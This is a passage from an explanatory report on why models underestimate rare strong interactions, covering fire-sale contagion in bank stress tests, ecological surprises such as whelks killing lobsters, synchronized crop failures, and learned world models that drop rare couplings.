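Cont and Schaanning call the sum the liquidity-weighted overlap. It can be large every day and have no effect, because f is zero until a bank breaches a limit. The overlap can also expose a bank to assets it does not own. If another bank loses money on foreign mortgages and sells government bonds to compensate, every owner of those bonds loses.

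Using data on European banks, Cont and Schaanning found that fairly large shocks could set off enough selling to change the results of stress tests, even with optimistic assumptions about market depth. A supervisor could not reproduce the effect just by making the original scenario harsher, because the extra losses fell on different banks. In *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, Pekárek (2022) combined their model with another and applied the combined model to the European Union's 2018 stress test. Fire sales added 69% to the banks' total losses.

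Other firms own the same assets as banks, so a test that covers only banks has the same weakness. Researchers at the Bank of England and University College London found that tests can severely underestimate fire-sale losses if they leave out assets shared between sectors, according to a summary by the trade site Finadium.

Firms can also affect each other in several ways at once. A bank that loses money may sell assets, default on its debts and stop lending in the same week. *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) models how such channels interact in the European financial system. Farmer and colleagues found that the same results from tests of individual banks were compatible with either a stable or an unstable system, much as the same marginal probabilities are compatible with many copulas. They also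 warn that regulators who set capital buffers without a system-wide model could make them far too small. The system's stability depends heavily on whether banks are willing to use their buffers, because a bank that refuses to let its buffer shrink has to sell assets instead, which spreads the loss.

In *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015), Poledna, Molina-Borboa and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out channels. They had data on four kinds of exposure between Mexican banks from 2007 to 2013: loans, derivatives, foreign exchange and securities. For each kind, they estimated how much of the banking system's value a bank's failure would put at risk. Looking at only one kind underestimated the total risk by up to 90%. The sum of the four separate estimates was also too low, because losses on one kind of exposure can make a bank default on another. A later study of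 Mexico, *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018), included securities that several institutions owned, and found that counting only direct exposures underestimated the risk by up to 50%.

All these studies compare a simple model with a fuller one, so they measure what the simple model leaves out only if the fuller one is right. The most uncertain part of the fuller model is usually how far a given sale would lower the price, which depends on how many buyers remain in a crisis.

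### Why debts between banks add less

In a theoretical paper, *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) found, by contrast, that contagion through the debts banks owe one another is often weak. They did not need a map of who owes what to whom.

Suppose a bank has a net worth of w and owes a fraction β of its liabilities to other banks. If its loans and investments outside the banking system lose X, its own net worth absorbs the first w. Other banks bear at most β(X − w) of the rest, and households, companies and other creditors bear the remainder. To bring down a group of other banks with a combined net worth of W, this amount must be at least W, so

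X ≥ w + W/β.

If two banks each have a net worth of 5 and β is 0.2, the first bank must lose 5 + 5/0.2 = 30 to bring down the second. Both would also fail if each independently lost 5. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, two independent losses of 5 or more have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while a single loss of 30 or more has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. In this example, contagion adds practically nothing to the risk that both fail.

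Glasserman and Young also limit how much the debts can add to the system's expected losses. If every bank has the same probability δ of failing from its own losses, then

expected losses with the debts / expected losses without them ≤ 1 + δ/(1 − β⁺),

where β⁺ is the largest β of any bank. If δ is 1% and β⁺ is 0.5, debts between banks add at most 2%. The bound applies to losses whose distribution has a tail no heavier than the exponential's. The added losses can be larger if banks differ greatly in size and depend heavily on one another for funding, as Glasserman and Young note.

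This is compatible with large losses from fire sales because a debt can only pass on an existing loss. If a bank repays 80 of the 100 it owes, its creditors lose 20 between them. A price fall hits every owner of the asset, including firms that never dealt with the seller, so the total loss can exceed the one that forced the sale. In the earlier example with ten funds, each fund's initial loss of 5 led to a further loss of 15. Glasserman and Young point out that falling market values and bankruptcy costs can magnify shocks in ways that simple spillovers do not.

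A supervisor who tested only the debts between banks might therefore find little coupling, correctly, and still miss the more dangerous kind.

Even for debts between banks, a small average effect does not rule out a rare disaster. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, found that contagion could be very unlikely but extremely widespread when it happened, as in Watts's threshold cascades. They warn that a system that survived large shocks in the past may not survive future ones. According to Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, a dense network of debts makes the system more stable when shocks are small, because many banks share each loss, but the same links spread the damage when shocks exceed a certain size.

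### Testing firms together

After the gilt crisis, the Bank of England ran the system-wide exploratory scenario, which it calls the first exercise of its kind in the world. The Bank asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would respond to the same two-week crisis. In the scenario, interest rates on gilts rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaulted.

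The exercise was a little like a co-simulation with people in it. Each firm used its own models, and the Bank compared and combined the answers. In a second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do, then asked them to respond again.

Comparing the answers showed that some firms' plans were incompatible. More than half of the fund managers regarded extra repo borrowing as a way to raise cash quickly. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had enough money but worried that their customers would default. Each bank's caution was sensible by itself and would have counted as a strength in a test of the banks alone.

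The sterling corporate bond market had a similar problem. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their buffers, and many schemes planned to raise the money by selling corporate bonds or withdrawing from funds that owned them. Insurers and banks wanted to sell corporate bonds too. Banks, the main short-term buyers, were willing to hold only about £4 billion, which left about £3 billion without a buyer. Even after the Bank lowered the price in the second round, £2 billion remained unsold. Other investors said they might buy, but only after weeks or months. The precautions that protected LDI funds from a repeat of 2022 had moved some of the selling pressure to the corporate bond market.

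Some of the firms' errors were in the opposite direction. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and collect a deposit, called initial margin, that rises when markets become volatile. The typical bank or broker predicted an increase nine times as large as the clearing houses did. The firms had extrapolated from earlier crises, but the clearing houses had already built those crises into their deposits. The Bank notes that extrapolating in this way could lead firms to underestimate the increase in another crisis.

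The gilt market held up, partly because LDI funds now keep enough collateral to survive a rise in interest rates of about 2.5 percentage points. Investors other than banks sold £4.7 billion of gilts, about an eighth of the 2022 figure. But after another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilt sales, banks would have been unwilling to buy more at the prices in the scenario.

The result also depended on the date, because a coupling that was harmless in the test could have become dangerous within a year. The exercise used the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that if a similar crisis had happened at that point and banks had cut their lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion of gilts, more than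 doubling total sales.

The Bank did not treat the results as a forecast. Firms reported what they thought they would do, and large firms made up most of the sample. The lower corporate bond prices did not cause many further sales, so the Bank did not find a full spiral in that market.

### Later exercises

French authorities began a similar exercise in October 2025 and planned to finish it in the summer of 2026. Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 countries, says that the French exercise also showed large differences between what firms expected and what happened in the exercise, especially over margin and access to cash. The European Central Bank took a less demanding approach, feeding the results of separate bank tests into a model that calculates how banks and other firms would react.

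According to the report, models built without firms' participation tend to use average behaviour, which weakens the feedback that matters most in a crisis, as averaging did in the branching model. But asking the firms takes much longer, firms may check their answers less carefully when nothing depends on them, and important foreign firms may not take part.

In December 2025, the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, which finance companies outside public markets. In June 2026 it sent participants a scenario of a five-year global recession, according to the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). In the scenario, share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%. *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported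 that more than 40 firms are taking part. The Bank expects to publish the results in early 2027, according to Central Banking's *BoE launches system-wide test on private markets*.

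## Ecosystems and harvests: strong interactions that earlier observation had not shown

The Bank of England could ask firms how they would react in a crisis, but ecologists have to watch species living together, or remove one and see what happens to the rest. Observation and removal can both miss an interaction that is weak under the conditions of the study.

### Most links are weak

The ecologist Robert Paine measured the strength of interactions by removing animals from patches of rocky shore. Let D be the amount of prey in a patch without the consumer, N the amount in a patch with it, and Y the number of consumers there. The effect of a single consumer is then

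(N − D)/(D × Y).

In *Food-web analysis through field measurement of per capita interaction strength* (1992), Paine reported the effect per grazer on young kelp for seven grazers on the coast of Washington State. If 100 young kelp plants grow on a patch without grazers and 60 grow on a patch with four, the effect is (60 − 100)/(100 × 4) = −0.1, so each grazer removes a tenth of the kelp that would otherwise grow. A few of the seven had strong effects, but most had weak ones.

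Weak links can help to keep a community stable. May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, imagined S species joined at random by a fraction C of all possible links. Each species by itself would return to its normal abundance after a small disturbance. When S is large, the whole community almost certainly returns too if

σ√(SC) < 1,

where σ is the typical strength of a link, relative to each species' own tendency to recover. For 100 species and C = 0.1, σ must be below about 0.32.

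As in the branching model, an average can hide a dangerous year. If σ is 0.2 in 99 years out of 100 but 0.4 in a drought year, the average σ meets the condition, but in the drought σ√(SC) is 1.26 and small disturbances grow. This is only an illustration, because May assumed random links of constant strength, and a real drought might end before the disturbances grew much.

*Weak trophic interactions and the balance of nature* (McCann, Hastings and Huxel, 1998) used models with only a few species and more realistic feeding. Predators and prey that depend strongly on each other tend to go through booms and crashes. Weak links to other species damped these swings, partly by diverting food that would have fed a boom. Dropping the weak links may therefore make a simulated community less stable than the real one.

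Other links are weak only on average. *Strong effects of weak interactions in ecological communities* (Berlow, 1999) reports experiments with mussels and predatory whelks, a kind of sea snail. Whelks eat mussels, but they also eat barnacles, which give young mussels a place to settle. The net effect on mussels varied from place to place and over time, and links with weak average effects could be among the most variable. If whelks cut the number of mussels by 40% in half the plots and raised it by 40% in the others, the average effect would be zero, and an ecologist who looked only at the average would miss the large effect in every plot.

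### Killer whales and sea otters

Fur hunters almost exterminated Alaska's sea otters, and the population was recovering for most of the twentieth century. In the 1990s it fell by about 25% a year across much of western Alaska. Estes, Tinker and colleagues (1998), in *Killer whale predation on sea otters linking oceanic and nearshore ecosystems*, concluded that killer whales were the likely cause.

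Estes doubted this at first. In several decades of watching otters he had never seen a killer whale eat one, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, and nobody published a scientific paper on such attacks until October 1998.

But the lack of sightings was weak evidence. Estes and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 otters had disappeared in six years. They calculated that even if killer whales had eaten all of them, their field teams would have seen only about five attacks. If the whales killed otters at a hundredth of that rate in earlier decades, the same amount of fieldwork would have had about a 5% chance of recording an attack.

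Just four killer whales could have eaten all 40,000 otters in six years if they ate nothing else. Each whale would need about five otters a day, or 1,825 a year.

The best evidence for predation by killer whales came from Adak Island, where some otters lived in a lagoon that the whales could not enter. The lagoon otters' numbers stayed stable from 1993 to 1997, while numbers in a nearby open bay fell by 76%. Researchers also found few carcasses on beaches, which made disease and starvation unlikely explanations.

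*Revisiting Estes et al. 1998*, Sridhar's interview with Estes, describes what followed. Sea urchins, which otters eat, became more numerous and destroyed kelp forests. Between 1987 and 1997, Estes and colleagues measured an eightfold rise in the weight of urchins and a twelvefold fall in the density of kelp. Ecologists already knew that otters protect kelp by eating urchins. But a model of only otters, urchins and kelp could have represented every link between them correctly and still predicted that the forests would survive.

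The reason killer whales would have started eating otters is less certain. Harbour seals and Steller sea lions, which killer whales also eat, had become scarce, and this may have caused the switch. Springer, Estes and colleagues (2003), in *Sequential megafaunal collapse in the North Pacific Ocean*, traced the change back to commercial whaling, which they thought had deprived killer whales of larger prey. Other marine biologists disputed both the timing and the idea that killer whales had ever relied on large whales. Kuker and Barrett-Lennard (2010), in *A re-evaluation of the role of killer whales*, argued that the evidence did not rule out disease or pollution as causes of the otters' decline. A cause that affected the whole island would not easily explain what happened in the lagoon, but the lagoon was only one site.

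### Lobsters and whelks

The evidence for a predator-prey reversal off the west coast of South Africa is experimental. Barkai and McQuaid (1988), in *Predator-Prey Role Reversal in a Marine Benthic Ecosystem*, compared the seabed around two islands 4 km apart. At Malgas Island, rock lobsters made up about 70% of the weight of living things on the seabed. They ate whelks, as well as young mussels before these could form beds. Marcus Island had almost no lobsters, but it had large mussel beds and 289 whelks per square metre, compared with 54 at Malgas.

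The water at the two islands was similar. Barkai and McQuaid kept eight lobsters in cages at Marcus to check that they could live there, and all eight were still alive more than nine months later. They then moved 1,000 lobsters from Malgas to Marcus and installed concrete shelters for them.

Whelks attacked the lobsters immediately, and a week later the researchers could not find a live lobster. Tagging might have injured the lobsters, so the researchers repeated the experiment five times with about 20 untagged ones. A lobster could escape for a while by swimming, but more whelks attached themselves each time it touched the bottom. On average, more than 300 whelks killed each lobster within 15 minutes.

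A lobster can eat a single whelk, but many whelks together could kill a lobster. Watts's threshold cascades work similarly, in that a node may withstand one failed neighbour but fail once several have. At Marcus, each square metre of seabed held almost 300 whelks of the kind that attacked. At Malgas it held 14, so 300 would have had to gather from about 21 square metres. Someone who studied only Malgas would have measured a strong effect of lobsters on whelks and had no reason to expect whelks to have a strong effect on lobsters. The cage experiment at Marcus had tested whether lobsters could tolerate the water, but not whether they could survive among free-moving whelks.

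One species of whelk survives at Malgas because a bryozoan, a colony of tiny animals, grows over its shell and deters lobsters. In the laboratory, researchers offered lobsters equal numbers of three types of whelk. Of the 242 whelks the lobsters ate, 6% were this species with its covering intact and 43% were the same species with its shell scraped clean. This protection may have helped the whelks multiply once lobsters became scarce at Marcus.

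Nobody knows for certain why lobsters first disappeared from Marcus. Barkai and McQuaid suggested a period of low oxygen in the early 1970s, but Wilcox reports in *When Snails Attack* that Barkai later blamed overfishing. Surveys in 2016 still found lobsters dominant at Malgas and none at Marcus.

It is also unknown how many whelks per lobster it takes to reverse the roles. Barkai could not get permits to repeat the large experiment. Wilcox reports that the west coast's lobsters have fallen to about 2.6% of their former numbers. Yet George Branch, who supervised Barkai's research, has found no other place where whelks have taken over.

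### How often animal populations crash

Ecologists remember these two cases because they were so surprising, which makes them poor evidence of how common such reversals are. Doak, Estes and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics*, asked established field ecologists whether they had ever seen a large change in a species' numbers caused by a process nobody had suspected. Most had seen at least one. The survey shows that surprises are a normal part of an ecologist's career, but it can't measure how often they happen, because nobody counted all the occasions when one could have happened.

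Sean Anderson and three other researchers looked for extreme events in 609 animal populations and found them in about 4%, according to the University of Washington's *Black swan events strike animal populations* (2017). For each population, they fitted a model that predicted the next count from the current one, with random variation that followed a Student-t distribution. They treated a low number of degrees of freedom as the sign of extreme events. A fall of five times the scale parameter has a probability of about 1 in 130 under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution, where the scale parameter is the standard deviation.

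The 4% is the share of populations, about 24 in all, with strong evidence of extreme events at some time in their records, not the chance of a crash each year. If the records averaged 30 years, that would be one affected population for every 750 years of records. The true share could be higher, because the team's simulations showed that such events are often undetectable in short or noisy records. But Science News' *Improbable ‘black swan’ events can devastate animal populations* cautions that the figure may not hold for animals in general.

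About 86% of the extreme events were falls. Science News explains that there is a limit to how fast animals can breed but not to how fast they can die. A forecaster who assumed that rises and falls were equally likely would therefore underestimate the risk of extinction.

Some of these crashes probably did not involve a change in any coupling. Cold winters caused the crashes of grey herons in England, for example, and are enough to explain them. Other species were involved in Scotland, however, where parasites and foxes caused red grouse to collapse in the 1970s. Some apparent crashes may have been animals temporarily moving away rather than dying, a possibility Youngflesh and Lynch raised in *Black-swan events* (2017), a letter to the journal that had published the study. Anderson, Branch and colleagues responded in the same issue with *Reply to Youngflesh and Lynch* (2017).

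A mass death of saiga antelopes in Kazakhstan in 2015 fits the definition of a rare strong coupling more closely. The University of Washington reports that more than a third of the world's saigas died within days. In *Saigas on the brink*, Kock, Orynbayev and colleagues (2018) found that the cause was a bacterium that normally lives harmlessly in healthy saigas. They linked the outbreak to unusually warm and humid weather but could not establish how the weather had made the bacterium deadly. A biologist who tested healthy animals in an ordinary year would have found the bacterium and concluded, correctly for that year, that it was harmless.

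Occasional years of heavy predation or disease can have a large effect on small populations. Roxanne Turgeon and colleagues analyzed almost 50 years of data on three isolated populations of bighorn sheep and mountain goats. Years with heavy cougar predation or outbreaks of pneumonia explained more of the annual change in numbers than crowding or the environment did, according to the American Society of Naturalists.

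Extreme weather can also make several species crash together. The online magazine Plus describes an Arctic island where winter rain freezes into a layer of ice over the plants. All the herbivores that spend the winter there decline at once, and the foxes decline a year later. Their numbers were most closely correlated in the rainiest winters, so data from ordinary winters would understate how often they crash together.

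Some extremes may be predictable. Bray and Wang (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, found mathematical regularities in how the numbers of plankton, shore molluscs and forest species vary, and used them to predict fluctuations larger than any in the historical data. The method works only if these regularities hold during the extreme event, and they might not if a predator starts to hunt a new species. Anderson's team recommended preparing for crashes instead of trying to predict them, for instance by keeping populations large enough to survive one.

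### Measuring interactions that change

Researchers can use long records to estimate how an interaction varies. In *Fluctuating interaction network and time-varying stability of a natural fish community* (2018), Ushio, Hsieh and colleagues used counts that divers had made every two weeks for 12 years in Maizuru Bay, Japan. They identified 14 interactions among the 15 most common species and estimated how strong each one was at each point in time.

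Their method predicts the number of one species at the next survey from the current numbers of the species that affect it:

xᵢ(t+1) = c₀(t) + Σ cᵢⱼ(t) xⱼ(t).

Here xⱼ is the abundance of species j, and cᵢⱼ(t) is the strength of its effect on species i at time t. An ordinary regression uses one value of cᵢⱼ for the whole record. This method fits a separate regression for each time t and gives more weight to surveys in which the community's state was similar to its state at t. The weight is e^(−θd/d̄), where d is the distance between the two states, d̄ is the average distance, and θ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If θ is zero, all surveys count equally and the method becomes an ordinary regression. If θ is 4, a survey at the average distance has about 2% of the weight of one in an identical state.

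The interactions changed in strength over time, and some changed type, for example from harmful to beneficial. In summer, when there were more species and weak interactions dominated, the community was more stable and its numbers fluctuated less. This fits May's condition and the models of McCann and colleagues.

Ushio and colleagues came close to measuring k(s), the strength of a coupling as a function of the system's state. But their estimate for any state relies on data from similar earlier states. If the switching condition had never occurred during the 12 years of surveys, no survey would have been similar enough to be useful, and the method would have extrapolated from calmer conditions, as an ordinary regression does.

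### Harvest failures in several regions at once

People also depend on ecosystems they manage, such as farmland, and poor harvests are more dangerous when they happen in several countries at once. Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023), in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated in climate and crop model projections*, tested whether a chain of models could reproduce past joint harvest losses.

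Kornhuber and colleagues studied the jet stream, a band of fast wind high above the middle latitudes, as the common cause. It sometimes forms large waves that stay in place for days or weeks, bringing heat and drought to some regions and rain to others. The researchers looked at patterns with five and seven waves around the northern hemisphere, called wave-5 and wave-7, and counted a week as a wave event if the waves were more than 1.5 standard deviations larger than the summer average. Weather data for the summers of 1960 to 2014 contained 62 wave-5 events and 54 wave-7 events.

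The model chain starts with a climate model that simulates winds, temperature and rainfall. A statistical correction called bias adjustment then brings the simulated weather closer to observations, and a crop model called LPJmL uses the corrected weather to calculate wheat and maize yields. The researchers compared these yields with real harvests in North America, western Europe, eastern Europe, India and East Asia, which together grow about two-thirds of the world's maize and 70% of its wheat.

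The climate models reproduced the winds well but mostly failed to reproduce the surface weather those winds bring. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and observed maps, averaged over four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Wave-5 | Wave-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Winds in the jet stream | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Temperature near the ground | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The match was even worse for rainfall. The problem therefore arose inside the climate models, before they passed any data to the crop model. Bias adjustment made little difference. Kornhuber and colleagues suggest that it optimises the data for conditions other than these unusual weeks.

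In years with more than one wave-7 event, real yields were about 7% below normal in East Asia, 6% in North America and 3% in eastern Europe. The average loss across all the regions was 2–3%, but the full model chain predicted essentially none.

For wave-5, the models overestimated the loss in North America by three percentage points and underestimated it everywhere else. These errors cancelled out, so the average across regions looked accurate and a check on total production would not have revealed either error.

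To find out which model caused the errors, the researchers also ran the crop model with a reconstruction of the real weather. The simulated yields were then within the margin of error in North America, eastern Europe and India, so the climate models had caused much of the problem there. Differences remained in western Europe and East Asia, so the crop model may also have contributed. Timing could be another reason for the errors. Real wave-7 events happen mostly in June and early July, but the simulated ones continued into August, when crops are at a different stage of growth.

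The models did better at predicting which regions would have poor harvests together. For each pair of regions, Kornhuber and colleagues calculated

LMF = P(both yields low, given more than one wave event) / P(both yields low, given no wave event).

Yields in North America and western Europe were both below their long-term trends in 6 of the 15 years with more than one wave-7 event and in 5 of the 20 years with none. The likelihood multiplication factor (LMF) is therefore 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. Each region's yield is below trend in about half of all years. If the two regions were independent, both would be below trend in about a quarter of years, which matches the rate in years without wave-7 events.

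The figures for a single pair are uncertain, because even if waves had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time. However, wave events generally raised the chance of joint low yields more than the chance of joint high yields, and the researchers found this difference significant across the regions.

The model chain mostly reproduced this pattern, especially for wave-5. The paper's title is accurate in that the models made the losses too small, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the models treated the regions as independent. A slightly warm week may be enough to push two simulated harvests just below their trends, so a model can produce the right number of joint low yields while making each one too mild. The test's threshold was also too moderate to show whether the models give the right probability to severe failures in both regions.

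In simulations of 2045 to 2099 with high emissions, the waves did not become consistently larger, and results from the four climate models differed on whether joint low yields would become more common.

In *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield responses to droughts and heatwaves*, Heinicke, Frieler and colleagues (2022) also concluded that such models are too mild. Part of the problem may be overconfidence about parameters rather than a missing or weak link. *Considering uncertainties expands the lower tail of maize yield projections* (2021) found that allowing for uncertainty in a model's parameters and in the future climate raised the projected probability of very low yields.

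Some recent models still leave out extreme weather. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* (2026) used a global model linking climate, crops and land use. Its climate component cannot simulate extreme events or local rainfall patterns, so the study included only the effects of temperature and carbon dioxide on yields. The researchers acknowledge that future losses may be larger than estimated because heat, drought, pests and air pollution are likely to reduce yields further in many regions.

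## How learned world models lose rare interactions

A learned world model gets its rules from data, whereas crop and climate models use equations that scientists wrote. Developers record many transitions, each consisting of a state of the world, an action and the state that followed, and train a model to predict the last from the first two. They can then test an AI system inside the model. If the recordings contain few examples of a coupling, the model may learn it badly or not at all.

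### Objects with their own rules

A factored world model splits the state into objects, such as the balls on a pool table. Each object has its own transition rule and a list of the other objects that affect it. The probability of the next state is then a product with one factor per object:

P(next state, given state and action) = Π P(xᵢ′, given the objects on i's list and the action),

where xᵢ′ is the next state of object i. The product saves data only if the lists are short. In pool they would be long, since any ball may hit any other. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, point out that a single list for all situations must include every possible influence, "no matter how unlikely".

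They proposed letting the lists change with the state. While two balls are far apart, neither affects where the other goes next, so each can have an empty list. This is called local independence, meaning that objects are independent except while they interact. The coupling strength k(s) is then zero throughout a region of states, and the switching condition is met when the system leaves that region. This suits rare strong couplings very well, as long as the model puts the edge of the region in the right place.

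Boyen and Koller described something similar two decades earlier in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (1999). They used the term "sparse interaction" for systems whose parts usually affect one another weakly but occasionally strongly. Their example was motorway traffic, in which one car may make an emergency stop directly in front of another.

In 2020, Pitis and colleagues assumed that someone would supply the list of objects. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model called FIOC-WM that learns both the objects and their interactions from images. It predicts the changing properties of an object, such as its position and speed, as

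next state of i = f_self(i) + Σ f_inter(i, j),

where the sum runs over the objects j that are interacting with i at that moment. A second part of the model estimates at each step which pairs are interacting. On simulated robot tasks, FIOC-WM needed less data to learn good behaviour than the world models its developers compared it with, and the behaviour generalised better.

A model that adds up pairwise interactions can miss threshold effects, for example when a factory stops only if two of its suppliers have failed. It could still predict the stoppage correctly if the factory's state included a running total, such as its remaining stock.

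### How much data factoring saves

Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, calculated how many recorded transitions are enough to make a model accurate in every state. Let |S| be the number of possible states, |A| the number of actions, k the number of objects' rules and m the number of regions with different lists. Apart from a factor that is roughly the same for both, an unfactored model needs

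|S|² |A|

transitions, while a factored one needs

m k² (|S|² |A| / m²)^(1/k).

With ten actions and five objects that have 100 possible states each, |S| is 10¹⁰ and the unfactored model needs 10²¹ transitions. The five objects form ten pairs, each either interacting or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. The factored model needs about 25 million transitions, far fewer than the number of possible states, so it must predict most states correctly without having seen them.

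A factored model can therefore correctly predict some unprecedented events. If it has learned how two balls collide, it may predict a collision between two balls that never met in the recordings. Experiments support this. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested models on states outside their training data. The accuracy of unfactored models dropped by 60–90% in some complex environments, while the researchers' own factored model stayed about as accurate as it was on familiar states.

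The theorem in *MoCoDA* depends on two conditions that matter for rare couplings: someone must already know the lists for every region, and the recordings must visit all the regions about equally often. In the example, each of the 1,024 regions needs about 25,000 transitions. If one kind of interaction occurs on only one step in a million, collecting 25,000 examples of it takes 25 billion steps, about 1,000 times as many as the formula gives.

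Independence from one step to the next also doesn't imply independence over a long simulation. Pitis and colleagues note that pool balls that are far apart now may collide later, so a good plan depends on where all of them are. An interaction with a one in 1,000 chance of happening at each step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 steps.

### Ordinary moments dominate the training

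Most training methods adjust a model to reduce its average error over all the recordings. As in the two-component example, leaving out a rare coupling hardly changes this average. Even if the omission makes the error 100 times as large on one step in a million, the average rises by only 0.01%.

Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) ran into this problem in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, using a simulated robot arm that had to reach one place and then another. The state included a switch that flipped when the arm passed the first place, which happened at most once per attempt. Because their training method also estimated the noise in the data, it could treat the flips as noise. They explain that rare transitions have "little impact on the likelihood or the fit" of a model, even when the task depends on them.

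Their remedy was to store rewarded attempts separately from unrewarded ones and to train on similar amounts of both. This works for events that have already happened and can be identified as important, here by their reward. Selecting data by outcome can also make the rare outcome look too common, so anyone estimating its probability has to correct for the selection.

Algorithms that choose the links between objects often rely on averages too. Wang, Xiao and colleagues keep a link from object i to object j if knowing i's state improves the prediction of j enough on average. Their measure is the mean of

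ln[ p(xⱼ′, given everything) / p(xⱼ′, given everything except xᵢ) ],

and they keep the link if the mean exceeds a fixed threshold. If the link improves the log-probability by 5 nats on one step in 1,000 and by nothing otherwise, the mean is only 0.005. Any threshold above that removes the link, much as the BIC did in the two-component example.

A lost link can also remove a whole object from the model. To simplify planning, their method drops objects that the AI system cannot affect and that do not affect anything it can affect. They give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock on the wall, where the clock is irrelevant. But if a caretaker locked one of the doors at midnight once a year, the clock's average effect would probably be below the threshold. The method would then drop the clock, and the planner could not use it to predict when the door would be locked.

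### Detecting an interaction

In *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains*, Chuck, Black and colleagues (2023) looked for individual interactions instead of average links. They tested their method on Breakout, an arcade game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of blocks. A randomly moved paddle hit the ball about once every 1,000 steps. In a second test, a robot gripper moving at random touched a block about once every 1,500 steps.

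Their detector compares two models of the ball. A passive model predicts the ball's next state from its current state alone, and an active model also uses the position of the paddle. There are three cases:

- Both models predict well. The ball is flying freely, so the detector reports no interaction.
- The active model predicts well and the passive model badly. The detector reports that the paddle has hit the ball.
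- Both models predict badly. The detector reports no interaction with the paddle, because the cause may be chance or another object, such as a block.

Chuck and colleagues then measured the strength of a link by averaging only over the detected interactions. In the example above, this gives 5 nats instead of 0.005.

The improvement was clear in the block-pushing task, which deducted points for touching some areas of the table. Wang, Xiao and colleagues' method scored −30 after five million steps, the same as a policy that never touched the block. The method that detected individual interactions scored −21.6 after 700,000 steps. Chuck and colleagues say the older method struggled because it missed infrequent interactions even when it found general relationships.

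The detector still works only if the active model predicts the interaction well, and the active model learns by reducing its average error. If an interaction is so rare that the active model never learns it, both models predict badly when it happens, and the detector misses it. In these tests the problem went away because the system learned to control the paddle and so produced more bounces to learn from, but nobody can collect more examples of blackouts this way.

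Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, tested another design on simulated boxes that a robot pushes around a table. For each box, a gate predicts whether it will move. If so, the model adds a predicted movement to the box's position. Otherwise it copies the old position exactly. They compared this sparse model with an unfactored one and with a baseline that always predicts no movement.

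The sparse model's overall error was 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than the unfactored model's, but nearly all the improvement came from boxes that stayed still. In scenes with eight boxes, the sparse model's combined position and angle error for boxes that moved was 0.466, compared with 0.470 for predicting no movement. Telling the model which boxes would move did not help, so in this case the main difficulty was predicting how far they would go.

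Thakkar and colleagues also varied a penalty that discourages the gate from predicting movement. The next table gives the results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, for one training run with three boxes.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes the gate missed | 19% | 30% |
| Predicted movements that were real | 94% | 97% |
| Overall error | 0.146 | 0.143 |

The overall error fell slightly even though the model missed many more movements. A developer who chose the penalty with the lowest overall error would have picked the worst detector of the five they tried.

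At first, a planner using either the sparse or the unfactored model never managed to push a box to a target. The planner tried out unfamiliar situations, and in many of them the sparse model's gate stayed off. After the researchers added information about contact and trained on more varied pushes, the planner succeeded 23% of the time with the sparse model, which was not significantly better than the 15% for random actions. It succeeded every time with the true simulator. These models were very small, and larger ones may do better. But the failure happened in the kind of situation that matters for vetting, where an AI system does things that the people who made the recordings did not.

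### Recombined training data

Developers can also use local independence to make more training data. If two balls move independently in two recordings, combining the first ball from one recording with the second ball from the other gives a possible transition that nobody recorded. Pitis and colleagues call this counterfactual data augmentation. Recombining n recordings of m independent objects gives up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 recordings of two balls give up to a million.

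Before accepting a combination, the method checks that the objects were independent in both recordings and are still independent in the new arrangement. Suppose that one of the 1,000 recordings shows a collision, and that about one in 1,000 random combinations puts the balls in contact. A perfect detector rejects the roughly 2,000 combinations that use half of the real collision and the roughly 1,000 that put the balls in contact. The remaining 997,000 are all correct, but none contains a collision. If the developers added all of them to the original recordings, collisions would drop from one in 1,000 training examples to about one in a million.

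If the detector misses every contact, the method also accepts the other 3,000. In about 1,000 of them the balls pass through each other, and in about 2,000 a ball changes direction for no reason. A single real collision would then be outnumbered by about 1,000 false examples of what happens when the balls touch.

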